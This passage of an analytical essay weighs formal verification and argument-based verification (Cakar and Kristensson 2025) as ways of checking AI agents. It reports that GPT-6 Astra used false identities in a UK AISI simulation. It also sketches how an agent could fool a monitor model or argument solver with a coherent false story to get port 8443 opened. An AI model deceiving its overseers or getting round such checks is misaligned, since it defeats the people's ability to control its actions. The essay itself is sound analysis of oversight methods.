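- The expected harm of each action stays below a limit. Somebody must then decide how to weigh an hour without payroll against a leak of medical records, and estimate the probability of each. An adversary's choices have no stable probability, because they depend on the defence.
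- The agent never does anything on a list of forbidden actions. A program can check this, but the list will be incomplete. Few people would have thought to list the false identities that GPT-6 Astra used in UK AISI's simulation.
- A second AI model classifies each action as harmless. The proof would then show only that the second model approves, and an attacker can try to fool that model too.

It is also unclear who should decide what the specification requires. The developer knows the system but wants to sell it. The operator knows the network but may care little about outsiders who are wrongly blocked. A public agency could represent those outsiders but would know less about the network. Even if a language model drafts the specification, someone still has to confirm that it expresses what people want, which is harder when it is hundreds of pages long.

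Even a clear requirement can change when engineers translate it into a form that a verifier accepts. The power grid problems in the verification competition involve sines and cosines, which the competition's specification language could not express, so the problems' designers built the grid's equations into the network under test. This is a sensible solution, but any error in those equations becomes an error in what the verifier proves.

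Supporters can reply that they do not need a complete definition of harmlessness. A proof that an agent cannot copy a model's parameters to an outside computer would be valuable on its own, and Gekker and colleagues give stopping unauthorised copying as one example for formal verification. This reply is convincing for separate, well-defined dangers. But the proposal then loses its original attraction, because a system with 20 proven properties may still do harm in a way that none of them covers. Nobody has yet written a specification of "harmless" in general that a verifier could use.

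### Whether an argument can be the verification

In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2025) suggest verifying AI systems without a specification when nobody can write one. They propose judging the systems by their arguments, as people already judge human experts, and using a structured argument as both the explanation and the verification.

In the demonstration, several AI agents write a risk assessment together. One program breaks the text into separate claims, and another labels pairs of claims by whether the first supports, attacks or is unrelated to the second. A solver then searches for large sets of claims that do not attack each other and that can answer every attack from outside the set. The user can also supply a list of facts, and the system flags any claim that a fact attacks.

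The solver follows exact rules, but it depends on labels from a language model. The best version of the model labelled 81.6 per cent of 434 test pairs correctly. If errors were independent, it would label all five links in a chain of argument correctly only about 36 per cent of the time (0.816⁵). The researchers use a slightly less accurate version in their system.

To show that the system could find errors, the researchers picked statements from the risk assessment and added facts that contradicted them. The system flagged the contradictions. This test shows that the system can work, but it doesn't measure how often the system misses errors when the facts were not chosen to contradict particular statements. The system also cannot detect a false claim that none of the facts addresses.

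An attacker could exploit this by writing a coherent story. In the port 8443 example, the agent might argue that the security firm is reputable, that its scan is urgent and that an urgent scan requires an open port. These claims support one another, so the solver would find nothing wrong. The system would flag the argument only if the user had supplied a fact such as "no scan is scheduled tonight".

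Cakar and Kristensson are right that arguments can help where no specification exists. A risk assessment has to answer the open question of what could go wrong, and a reviewer can use a map of its claims to find the weak ones. But the claims can be consistent and still be false, and only comparing them with outside facts checks them without relying on the system's own output.
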